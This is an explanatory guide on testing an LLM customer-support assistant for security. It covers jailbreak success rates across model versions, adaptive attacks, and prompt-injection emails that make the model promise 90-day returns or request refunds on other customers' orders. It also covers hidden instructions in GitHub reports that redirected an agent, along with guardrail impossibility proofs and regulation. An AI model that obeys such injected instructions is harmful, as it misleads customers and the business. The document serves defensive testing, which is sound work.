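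Some measures show no change between model versions. *AI Security Leaderboard* looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than 75% of requests in at least one subject. It found none in the latest Claude and GPT models or in the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This is reassuring about the worst failures, but the measure would not detect a rise from 2.72% to 8.19%.

Replaying old attacks on a new model can also make it look safer than it is. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used an evolutionary search to develop separate attacks against four generations of Google's open Gemma models. From the oldest generation to the newest, these attacks succeeded 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3% of the time. When Mitra tried each set on the other generations, only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks worked.

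After an upgrade from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, new attacks would have succeeded 33.7% of the time, while the success rate of replayed old attacks would have fallen from 19.0% to less than 7%. A team that only replayed its old attacks would have concluded that the new model was safer. Mitra ran the search for new attacks only three times per model and treats the models' ranking as directional, although every run on Gemma 3 gave a higher rate than any run on Gemma 2 or 4. A larger judge model also confirmed only 74% of the harmful verdicts it checked.

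The shop should therefore test every new model with a new adaptive attack as well as its saved ones. If it can't keep every old attack, the most useful ones to keep are those that worked on robust models. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks which worked on the most robust models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, whereas attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

### A model update that undoes a result

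Before the launch, 3 of the shop's 1,000 attack emails got the assistant to make a false promise. The upper confidence bound was about 0.9%, just under the gate's limit of 1%. The assistant's code requested the model by its general name, and the provider later pointed that name at a newer version. The next run produced 34 false promises, with a confidence interval of about 2.4% to 4.7%.

The emails that now work politely claim that someone on the phone promised a 90-day return. They contain no hidden text, and the new model tends to accept the claim. All the tests with a stand-in still pass, so the shop pays out no extra money, but customers are receiving written promises the shop never meant to make.

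A developer adds an instruction to the system prompt to honour only promises recorded on the order. That reduces the count to 6 in 1,000, but the upper bound is still 1.3%, so the version fails the criterion. The shop therefore needs to be able to switch back to the old model while it works on the problem.

### Pinning, staged release and rollback

Pinning means requesting one exact version of a component, usually by date or number, so that an update takes effect only when the team chooses it. A model's name isn't precise enough. A test record that gives only "GPT-5.6", for example, doesn't identify which version the team tested, because OpenAI updated the model in August 2026 and published a new safety report covering jailbreaks and prompt injection.

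Even if the shop pins a model version, the provider may still change its own filters. The provider will also eventually retire that version, so the shop should start testing the replacement when the retirement date is announced. A pinned model also keeps weaknesses that might be fixed in a newer one. If a provider doesn't offer fixed versions, the nightly run is the shop's only warning of a change, and the shop should call the provider if it sees a jump in the results on a night without code changes.

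In a staged release, a few users get the new version first. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and planned general availability in the following weeks. The shop could start more cautiously by sending copies of real emails to the new version and logging its replies and refund requests without acting on them. If the results look normal, the new version could answer 10% of emails, then all of them.

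Each stage needs to last long enough for faults to appear. If the shop gets 400 emails a day, the assistant handles 40 of them in the 10% stage. A fault that affects one email in 200 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 600 emails, so this stage would have to last 15 days. Even then, an attacker may not write during that time, so a staged release mainly tests how the assistant treats honest customers and can't replace the attack tests.

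The shop also needs the criteria for stopping or rolling back (returning to an earlier version) that Booth and colleagues call for under RV.2.2. It could decide to switch the assistant off and send all emails to staff after one confirmed leak of a customer's data, and to return to the previous version if the upper bound for false promises exceeds 1% on two consecutive nights.

Restoring only the old model may create a combination nobody has tested, because the team may have reworded the prompt for the new model. The shop therefore has to archive each release so that it can restore the model, prompt, settings and index together. The team should also test the old version against any attacks discovered since it was replaced, because restoring it may reopen a flaw. If the provider has already retired the old model, the shop will need people to answer the emails instead.

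### Returning production findings to the tests

Once customers use the assistant, some of the best new test cases come from its logs. Booth and colleagues also recommend following public databases of vulnerabilities and incidents, and testing models frequently.

Suppose the alert for refund requests on the wrong account goes off 11 times in one afternoon. Each email claims to come from a courier and quotes a real order number. The code blocks every request, so the shop loses nothing, but the model acts on the courier story each time. A developer replaces the names and order numbers with invented ones, writes some variations, and adds them all to the nightly run. To follow practice RV.3, the team also looks for the root cause and for similar flaws, so it checks whether the same story works on the order lookup.

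Alerts catch only what someone thought to look for. An injection that obtains an ordinary-looking refund on the sender's own order won't trigger an alert, so someone at the shop should also read a random sample of paid refunds. If 2% of paid refunds came from injections, a random sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one, though the reader would still have to recognise it.

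### Whether guardrails could ever be complete

A team might hope that enough rounds of testing and fixing would eventually produce guardrails that stop every attack. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that this is impossible. The argument adapts a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which says, roughly, that any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, based on the length of computer programs:

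1. An organisation has a policy on which prompts are unacceptable. Its guardrails together act as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify.
2. At first, prompts can be of any length. There are then infinitely many unacceptable ones, because an attacker can always lengthen a bad prompt by adding a harmless request and telling the model to ignore it.
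3. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
4. Suppose the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some x. A program could then try every prompt and every proof until the checker accepts one, and output that prompt. It needs only some fixed code and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For large n, the program is shorter than n bits and yet outputs x, which contradicts the statement.
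5. The checker therefore never accepts such a proof, even though the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

Vassilev concludes that every finite set of guardrails will miss some adversarial prompts, and extends the result to real models, which accept only a limited amount of text.

The proof supports this conclusion less directly than it seems to. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output x, while a guardrail has to decide whether x is acceptable. A filter can block x without proving anything about program length. A filter that rejected every email would stop every adversarial prompt, but it would make the assistant useless. If prompt length is limited, there are finitely many prompts, so a complete list of the bad ones exists in principle.

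Vassilev's practical argument is stronger. Nobody has the resources to check every prompt that fits into a modern model, and there are practically endless ways to disguise a request in human language. Adaptive attacks have also succeeded against a dozen published defences, which supports this argument.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a limit on checking programs written by AI agents. A gatekeeper reads each program and decides whether it may run. One requirement is that a program must never perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. Watching a program run will eventually reveal any violation, but no finite set of checkable rules can approve every program that meets this requirement without also approving some that violate it.

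The difficulty comes from programs that work on a puzzle and open the safe only if they solve it. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. That program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. A gatekeeper that could approve every safe program and no unsafe ones could also identify every puzzle without a solution, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out.

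A time limit makes the question answerable, but not quickly. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. A gatekeeper that is right about every program must therefore spend about as long checking some programs as they are allowed to run.

Pérez-Acle also proves that a gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program if it can use a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The support assistant already works much like this. It submits an order number to one of a few tools, and ordinary code can check each request completely. If the shop added a tool that ran scripts written by the model, Pérez-Acle's impossibility theorem would become much more relevant.

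### What follows for testing

Neither result measures how likely a successful attack is. Pérez-Acle explicitly does not claim that deployed agents fail and gives no probability of harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and watching for 128 steps caught all of those. Programs written to defeat a gatekeeper succeeded against every gatekeeper that stopped before the full time limit. This limitation therefore matters mainly when someone is trying to exploit it, which is the usual situation in security.

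Testing is still useful despite these results, because knowing that some prompt will work doesn't tell us whether an assistant fails once in ten attempts or once in ten million. Vassilev points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding such a prompt, and that new rules can block prompts that worked against the old ones.

*IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026. In a statement on 9 June, NIST concluded that organisations should move from a "one and done" approach to continuous monitoring and updating. Red teams would constantly look for new adversarial prompts, developers would update the guardrails against them, and operators would prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

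This advice is sound even if one doubts the proof, because the measured changes between model versions are reason enough to keep testing. But the wording of an email can't change who owns an order, so a correctly written ownership check is an exception to Vassilev's claim, in the same statement, that some prompt can potentially defeat "any defensive infrastructure".

The shop's limits on refunds serve NIST's aim as well, because they reduce what an attacker can gain from a new injection.

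## Who should take part and who decides

Someone at the shop has to be responsible for those limits. If the developer who wrote the refund check moves to another project, a successor may raise the daily limit at the product manager's request without realising that it caps what an attacker can take. Under task PO.2.1, which Booth and colleagues rate High, an organisation creates or changes roles to cover every part of the lifecycle and reviews them periodically. The roles should include model development, model operations and data science. The NIST profile does not assign tasks to specific roles, so a team has to do so based on what each kind of specialist knows.

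### What each role knows and misses

Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe two tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on proprietary agent products. Afterwards they asked the developers which protections they had relied on. One product, an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes fixes, starts work when someone tags a report. Its developers held that this person was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the testers could hide instructions in a report that the assistant would read and the person adding the tag would not see. The two tests show how competent people in different jobs come to make such mistakes, but not how common the mistakes are.

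AI developers and data scientists know how a model behaves and how to measure it. At the shop, the data scientist chooses the model, writes the system prompt and trains the fraud filter. People in this job tend to fix a flaw with a better prompt or more training data, even when a check in the code would be more reliable. They may also judge safety by measures of usefulness. For example, the GitHub assistant's list of permitted commands came from those it often used in benchmark tests, and some of them could be made to run other programs. The data scientist should be responsible for the checks on training data, the attack success rates and the judge's error rates.

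Application developers know how the parts connect and make most of the fixes. Their typical mistake is to trust whatever another part of their own system sends them. For example, the developer who wrote the refund tool assumed that the model would pass on only the sender's orders. Application developers should own the threat model, the checks in the code and the tests that use a stand-in for the model.

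Security specialists include security architects, who decide how to divide a system and what each part may access, and application security engineers, who review code, run tools and help developers with fixes. Both know how permissions fail, but they may be less used to a component that nobody can fully patch, and protections that suit ordinary software can miss attacks made through an agent. For example, the GitHub assistant's developers trusted a cloud setup that already hosted other applications, but its monitoring didn't flag the attack because the malicious commands came from a trusted internal service. Security specialists should be responsible for the design review and the draft criteria for the release gate.

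Penetration testers are good at combining small weaknesses into an attack, but they work with the product for only a few days and may not know what a normal refund looks like. They should be responsible for their findings and the retests. Somebody also has to plan the work, and the red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) includes an "attack planner/conductor" in the red team. One of the shop's two testers could take that role.

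Operations staff know what happens on the live system, including what it costs to run and which passwords it uses. They can easily miss an attack that resembles ordinary use, especially if the logs weren't designed to reveal attacks. Eykholt and colleagues report that the agents' intermediate steps were not always logged, which makes it harder to learn afterwards why an agent misbehaved. The shop's operations engineer should therefore specify before release what the logs must contain, and should be responsible for the alerts, the live passwords and the off switch.

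The domain expert is the head of customer service, who has read thousands of complaints and knows which stories dishonest customers tell. This person probably can't predict whether those stories will work on a model, but should be responsible for the list of harmful outcomes and write realistic false claims for the testers. Other products need other experts. Sinha and colleagues suggest psychologists or sociologists for harm to users' mental health, and chemists or virologists where a model might help someone develop weapons.

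The product owner decides what the product is for and when it should launch. Majumdar and colleagues advise the people behind a project to state at the start what they want from the system and what it must never do. The product owner should be responsible for that statement. Because the product owner has the most to lose from a delay, they are a poor choice to decide whether a flaw is tolerable.

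That decision belongs to the risk owner, the person who accepts the residual risk. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* recommends assigning clear ownership of each system's risk profile and assessing risk as part of deployment rather than after launch. The risk owner knows what losses the company can tolerate but may not understand the technical findings, so a report that gives only a severity score, such as 7.4, is not much help.

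### Who does what

In the table, D means the role does the task, A means it approves the result, C means it gives advice, and I means it is informed. A dash means the role doesn't need to take part.

| Task | AI developers | Application developers | Security specialists | Testers | Operations | Field expert | Product owner | Risk owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model and requirements | C | D | C | – | C | C | A | I |
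| Design review | C | C | D | C | C | – | I | A |
| Checks on models and data | D | C | A | – | I | C | – | – |
| Code checks and tests with a stand-in | C | D | A | – | I | – | I | – |
| Attack tests on the real model | D | C | A | – | C | C | I | I |
| Penetration test | C | C | C | D | C | C | I | A |
| Fixes | C | D | C | A | I | – | I | I |
| Release decision | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | A |
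| Monitoring and rollback plan | C | C | A | – | D | C | I | I |

The product owner approves the requirements, because these define the product, but does not approve anything that depends on whether the product is secure enough. The product owner prepares the case for release, and the risk owner decides. However, a version that passes every criterion can be released under approval given in advance. The testers approve fixes, because a developer who has put time into a fix is likely to believe that it works.

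The shop's risk owner is the finance director, who can accept the cost of refunds for false claims but not a known leak of customers' addresses.

The table alone would not have prevented the leak through the refund receipt. The script that looks for unlisted tools did not flag the refund tool, because it was already on the list. The shop also needs a rule that a second person reviews any change to what a tool returns. With that rule, the security engineer might well have asked why the refund tool needed to return an address.

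A reviewer must also not have worked on the design. If the security architect helped design the assistant, the application security engineer should review it. An organization with only one security specialist should keep that person out of the detailed design or bring in a reviewer from elsewhere.

People need training to do these jobs, which task PO.2.2, also rated High, covers. Booth and colleagues want the training to fit each role, cover threats to AI models and possible mitigations, and include periodic proficiency checks. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) notes that companies increasingly involve policy analysts, domain experts and product managers in red teaming, and that they may not know the vocabulary of adversarial prompting.

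The shop could do most of this in an afternoon with the deliberately weakened copy of its assistant. Developers would try to get a refund by email, and the data scientist would find where an ownership check is missing and add it. The employees who approve large refunds would read ten of the model's summaries, three of them misleading, and compare them with the original emails. The finance director would learn why an attack that usually fails is still dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. Six months later, the security engineer could check everyone's skills by planting a new flaw in the test environment and seeing who finds it.

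### Five people and no security staff

Suppose a smaller company has a founder, a product manager who also answers customers, and three developers, one of whom looks after the model and the servers. None of them has worked in security. The table still applies, but each person is responsible for several columns.

The first developer writes the refund code and the second reviews it, and they swap roles for the order lookup. The third developer runs the nightly attacks and the alerts. The product manager writes the false claims, and the founder is the risk owner. One developer gets half a day a week to lead on security, because without reserved time the role will probably disappear in the first busy month.

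*Bridging Security and Agility* (Thool, 2026) offers some evidence on what helps small teams. Thool surveyed software practitioners and followed one agile team as it added a scanner to its pipeline to test running web applications. Complicated reports and interruptions hindered the work, while more automation and dedicated engineering support helped. A single team is a narrow basis for advice, and its software was not an LLM application, but confusing scanner reports would probably also hinder a team building a chatbot.

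Eykholt and colleagues think typical developers no longer have the expertise to secure the attack surface of agents. They want researchers to supply ready-made protections, such as a hardened sandbox (an isolated place to run code) that a developer can add with a simple call. A team of five should use such protections where they exist, though it can still misconfigure them. For example, the open-source agent OpenClaw applies permission rules at several levels with complex precedence, so users may weaken protections by mistake.

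The team can save more effort by building fewer features. If the assistant only drafts refunds and an employee clicks to pay them, the assistant has no payment tool for attackers to exploit. At 20 refunds a day, this takes the employee perhaps 20 minutes. The code still has to check who owns each order.

Someone outside the team needs to do some of the work. All three developers know the design, so none of them can review it independently, and the founder also wants the product to launch. The team could hire an outside tester for two days at £1,000 a day, £2,000 in total, with half a day spent on the design and the rest on the finished assistant. The founder should write down the criteria for release before the tester starts, and all five should receive the report so that it is harder for one person to play down a finding.

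### What practitioners report

Assigning roles doesn't settle what happens when a tester finds a problem that is expensive to fix. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with such testing. The interviewees included testers inside companies, outsourced testers, engineers who tested alongside other duties, a product manager, an outside expert and five university researchers. Ren and colleagues used the first two interviews to refine their questions.

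Testing usually came late. Eleven participants said it happened after the developers had built the software, and four said it happened just before public release, though these counts seem to refer only to the later 15 interviews. A serious finding at that stage means costly rework, and several participants described pressure to find fewer problems. One said that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that they should let the defenders, or "blue team", win. Another had managed to pause the sensors that fed a weather-prediction system. The flaw was in the architecture and the defenders couldn't repair it, so the organisation's leaders ordered the attacks to stop.

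Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. They also found that red teams tended to be small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Elsewhere, red teaming had been reduced to compliance. One expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, which was enough to avoid the regulator's attention.

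Bringing in experts didn't always help either. The psychologists who advised the makers of a therapy chatbot were unfamiliar with how generative AI works. Their questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when the chatbot sent them. The shop's head of customer service could make a similar mistake by assuming that customers will write to an assistant the way they write to a person.

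This is useful evidence that such pressure exists, but not of how common it is. Ren and colleagues recruited partly through participants' own contacts, more than half of the participants had tested AI for less than a year, and nobody checked their accounts against other records. Most of the testing concerned harmful content, and the study left out people whose work didn't involve harm to users. Resistance might be weaker for security flaws, because a demonstrated theft is hard to dispute, or stronger, because fixing them is more likely to require a redesign.

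Given these interviews, the NIST profile seems to undervalue task PO.2.3, which is to obtain senior management's commitment to secure development and tell everyone involved about it. Booth and colleagues rate it Medium, below the tasks on roles and training, but a well-trained tester can do little if management wants the defenders to win.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* draws on 22 interviews with people who create or reuse sets of attack prompts. Twenty of them treated red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, and two treated it as the detection of inappropriate content. The researchers attribute this difference to training in reinforcement learning or in language processing. This explains less than it seems to, because at least 12 of the 14 participants who described themselves as experts in language models or language processing must have been in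 the larger group. The choice still affects how people test. Those who search count successful attacks and try to cover more of the space, while those who detect compare a model's answers with labels fixed in advance.

The sample provides little evidence of how companies divide security work. All 22 participants had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students, and only 3 of the 16 people invited from industry took part. The recruitment also excluded work on security exploits. However, 19 of the 22 concentrated on single prompts rather than whole conversations, so a company that hires from this group should explicitly ask for multi-turn attacks.

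There seem to be no published studies of which mix of people finds the most flaws in an LLM application, and no surveys of how developers and security staff share the work. Promptfoo, which makes a testing tool, quotes NIST guidance that the quality of red teaming is related to the team's background and expertise, and says OWASP recommends including AI engineers, cybersecurity experts and ethics or compliance specialists. This advice is reasonable, but it is expert opinion. A company with several similar products could test it by giving teams with different mixes of people the same weakened application and the same number of hours.

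### The case for independent testers

The argument for having outsiders test a system depends on four premises.

1. People who build a system make assumptions that they don't notice.
2. Someone who shares an assumption is unlikely to test it.
3. Someone who would pay for a finding, in money, time or standing, has a reason to look less hard or report it more gently.
4. Testers from outside the project share fewer of its assumptions and pay less for what they find.

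If all four are true, at least some of the testing should go to people from outside the project.

The IBM tests support the first premise well, since both development teams had relied on protections that failed. On the second, one of Ren and colleagues' participants said that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for bugs along the same lines and become less creative. This is one person's impression, but an example shows why it could matter. Suppose each of two testers misses a given flaw 40% of the time. Both miss it only 16% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 40% of the time if they share every assumption, in which case the second tester adds nothing. Nobody has measured where real pairs fall between these extremes.

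The interviews support the third premise most directly, but they also weaken the fourth. The tester whose boss wanted the defenders to win and the tester who had to stop attacking the weather system each worked for an outsourcing firm. A contractor is independent of the design but still depends on the client for the next contract, so the terms of the work have to help secure the tester's independence. At the shop, the testers should send their full report directly to the finance director, their fee shouldn't depend on the result, and the product manager should be able to end the test early only to prevent damage.

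The organization can give outside testers the code and diagrams to address the common objection that outsiders lack context and waste days learning what any employee could tell them. Eykholt and colleagues had these materials for the GitHub assistant and said that this sped up their analysis, although a determined attacker could have inferred much of the same information. A thorough briefing may also pass on the developers' assumptions, so the testers could spend the first day as ordinary customers and read the design documents on the second.

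Cost is a better objection. At £1,000 a day each, two testers for five days cost £10,000, more than the £9,000 a year that the shop expects to lose to false claims. The test would not be worth its price if only those refunds were at risk, but it is worth it here because the assistant also handles customers' addresses. A product that only answers questions about opening hours could do without such a test.

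Delay is less of a problem if the organization books its testers when it sets the launch date. *PersonaTeaming* observes that red teaming competes for time and attention within release cycles, so an agreed booking also helps keep other work from taking that time.

Being an outsider does not make an assessor more skilled, and an experienced employee will probably find more problems than a novice from a consultancy. The argument for outsiders supports adding them while keeping the people who know the system.

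### Employees, contractors and the public

| Testers | Advantage | Weakness | Best use at the shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees from another team | They know the business and can test every week | They may share the company's assumptions and answer to the same managers | Design review and checks on new tools |
| Contractors | They bring experience from other products and can sign an agreement to see the code | They have few days and may want to please the client | The main test before release |
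| The public | Many people try many approaches | They send duplicates, know little about the inside and choose what interests them | A reward programme once the known flaws are fixed |

The public should test the application last, because if the shop offered rewards before running its own tests, it would pay strangers to find problems that a developer could have found in an hour. The shop also has to give public testers a copy of the application with invented customers, along with written permission to attack it. One participant in the interviews by Ren and colleagues described a compromise, in which the company recruited especially aggressive users and placed them among its professional testers.

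OWASP publishes criteria for evaluating red-teaming providers and tools, which the shop could use when choosing a contractor. It could also ask each firm for a sample report with the client's name removed. If the report lists only offensive replies from the model, the firm probably tests models and may never look at the refund code. A firm that reports only ordinary web flaws may not know how to attack the model.

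The shop should also avoid hiring the same team every time. *Security practices in AI development* points out that repeating a red-team exercise doesn't necessarily widen its coverage if the team is chosen the same way each time. The shop could keep one tester, who remembers last year's flaws, and replace the other.

### When several organisations share the work

The shop controls only part of its product, so it needs an agreement like the one Booth and colleagues suggest between the model producer, system producer and acquirer.

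Suppose the shop starts selling its assistant to a furniture store. The model producer is best placed to test the model itself, announce new versions and fix weaknesses through training. The shop has to test the model in its application, because the producer has never seen the refund tool. The furniture store connects its own order database, decides which employees have access and perhaps raises the refund limit to £500. That limit would be ten times the one the shop tested, so the two companies should agree in advance who assesses the change.

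One company can have more than one of these roles. The NIST profile counts fine-tuning as model development, so the shop takes on some of a model producer's tasks when it trains its fraud filter. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, also allows one organisation to hold several roles, and indicates who is primarily responsible for each of its principles. The AI Standards Hub, which has run consultations on the standard in Britain, expects it to clarify the roles of developers, system operators and data custodians, and to give companies a common baseline to cite in purchasing.

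Without an agreement, each party may assume that another has done the work. Eykholt and colleagues write that cloud providers define which duties fall on the customer, while AI developers often leave security to the model, through ambiguous prompts, or to users who can't fully assess the risks. In their second test, a platform for building agents placed few restrictions on code because its makers expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent to serious use. But the platform also stored data from one session where another could read it, which customers could not have fixed themselves.

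An agreement between the shop and the furniture store might cover the following points.

| Question | Model producer | Shop, as system producer | Furniture store, as acquirer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does it test? | The model, before each new version | The whole assistant, on each version it sells | Its own data connections, accounts and limits |
| What must it tell the others? | Version changes, known weaknesses and retirement dates | Test scope, open findings and safe settings | Changes to limits or data, and suspected attacks |
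| Who acts after a serious flaw? | Repairs the model or offers an earlier version | Restricts the tools and issues a fix | Switches the assistant off and answers customers itself |

The shop may have little power to negotiate with a large model producer, which will usually offer everyone the same terms. It can still read what the producer publishes and fill the gaps with its own tests. Task PO.1.3 is to communicate security requirements to suppliers. If the supplier won't accept a requirement, the shop at least learns what it has to handle itself.

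However, testing may be impossible if a supplier's terms forbid attacks. This is more likely to affect the furniture store, which can't see the shop's code. The store would find it hard to follow Booth and colleagues' advice to test acquired models thoroughly, because a buyer who attacks a supplier's live service without permission may break its contract and harm other customers. The store has several other options.

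The store can first ask for written permission to test for two days, using a separate trial account with invented data. If the seller refuses, the store can ask for evidence about the version it would buy: who tested it, what they tried, how many attempts they made and which findings are still open. A certificate without these details is hard to use, because it could describe a test of the model alone.

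The store can also test its own side without the supplier's help. One of its developers replaces the assistant with a stand-in that makes two requests to the store's systems, one for every customer's orders and one for a £5,000 refund. Both requests fail if the assistant's login can read only one customer's orders at a time and the store's payment system enforces the refund limit. The test shows how much damage such requests could do, but not how often the assistant would make them.

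Anything left untested is a residual risk, which the store's own risk owner has to accept or refuse. If the supplier offers neither access nor evidence, and the assistant can't work without a login to the whole customer database, the store should buy a different product.

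## What laws and standards require before release

The furniture store can refuse to buy an untested assistant, but whether the law requires the software shop to test it depends on what the assistant does, where the shop sells it and how the shop delivers it. As of December 2026, none of the rules in the table specifically requires a prompt injection test for an ordinary customer-service assistant. The rules in the first four rows are binding law, and the rest are voluntary unless a contract or an authority requires them.

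| Rule | Who it covers | Before release | Evidence | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Security suited to the risks | Technical file with signed test reports | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Documentation for the EU's AI Office | In application since 2 August 2025 |
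| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected software and hardware sold in the EU | Risk assessment; no known exploitable vulnerabilities | Technical file, test reports, declaration of conformity | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of public generative AI services that could sway opinion | Security assessment and filing | Assessment submitted to the authorities | In force since August 2023 |
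| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Providers of generative AI services | Tests with fixed pass marks | Scores and records | In effect since 1 November 2025 |
| US attestation form | Suppliers whose federal customer asks for it | Checks for vulnerabilities | Signed form | Each agency's choice since January 2026 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code | Developers and operators of AI systems | Security testing of everything they release | No fixed form | Available since 2025 |

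### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as sorting job applications or assessing whether someone is creditworthy. Annex I covers AI in products already covered by safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. David C's example of a tool that scores CVs for a recruiter would be high-risk, unlike an assistant that answers emails about kettles.

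Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against poisoned data, poisoned models and inputs designed to make the model err. A candidate who uses prompt injection to raise their score, such as a hidden line in their CV, is clearly an outsider changing the output, although the article doesn't name this attack.

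Article 9 requires providers to test before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have set in advance, which is close to a release gate with rate criteria. The provider keeps the test logs and has the responsible people date and sign the reports. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider also checks its own compliance.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

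A system already on the market when the duties start to apply to it has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A recruiter's tool released in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Companies and regulators may well disagree about whether replacing the model is a significant design change. The tests of model updates suggest that it should often count, since even a point release can undo earlier security gains.

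Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their producers have to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, except for the article on fines, which followed a year later.

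The shop doesn't have these duties, but it benefits a little from them. The Act requires producers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation of the models' capabilities and limits. The adversarial testing concerns much larger dangers, such as help with building weapons, so a good result is little evidence that a stranger can't get a refund.

The Act exempts testing done before a system reaches the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the law). A developer can therefore attack an unfinished system without first meeting the Act's requirements for a finished one. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a recruiter who tries out a new tool on real applicants can't rely on it.

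### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act matters more to the shop because it covers connected software whatever its purpose. A company that sells a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if the company is based outside the EU. Whether the support assistant counts as a product under the Act depends on how the shop delivers it.

The Act doesn't apply while the shop uses the assistant only to answer its own customers, because the shop isn't selling a product. It probably doesn't apply either if the furniture store uses the assistant through a browser. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's guidance excludes web applications that people only access remotely but includes software that runs on the user's side. If the store instead installs a program from the shop to connect its order database,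 that program is a product. The Act then also covers the part on the shop's servers, because the shop designed that part and the program can't work without it.

The Commission published this guidance on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects the authorities that check products to refer to it. The shop would still be regulated if it offered only the browser version. Online services may fall under other EU laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide. The assistant handles customers' addresses, which are personal data, and the GDPR requires companies that handle such data to have, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing their safeguards.

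If the shop does supply the program, it has to assess the security risks, take care that components from other companies don't undermine the product, and compile a technical file before selling the program. The file contains the risk assessment, a description of how the parts fit together, a list of software components and the test reports. The shop then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. It has to keep the file for at least ten years.

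The Act requires stricter checks for certain categories, such as password managers, firewalls and smart-home assistants. A customer-support assistant isn't in any of these categories, so the shop can do the assessment itself. After the sale, the shop must handle vulnerabilities and run "effective and regular tests and reviews" for a support period that is normally at least five years.

Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, a date that Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) still gave in September 2026. They apply to products sold before then only after a substantial modification, a change that affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the intended purpose. A new model version that makes the assistant easier to hijack could qualify, even if the code stays the same.

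The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on sale. A manufacturer must give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability. This duty applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited it without the system owner's permission. The shop wouldn't have to report that its own testers obtained an address, but it would have to report the leak if a dishonest customer had exploited it on the furniture store's system. The shop can meet the deadline only if its logs show what happened. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

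### What counts as a known exploitable vulnerability

The Act's main test at release is that a product has no known exploitable vulnerabilities. The European Union defines an exploitable vulnerability as one an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions". This definition makes the rule more workable for LLM applications. Without it, the rule might seem to ban all of them, since prompt injection is widely known to work.

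The address leak is exploitable, because any customer could have used it. A hidden instruction that makes the model request a refund is probably not exploitable if the code always refuses the request, because the attacker gains nothing. This reading gives companies a legal as well as a technical reason to enforce their limits in code.

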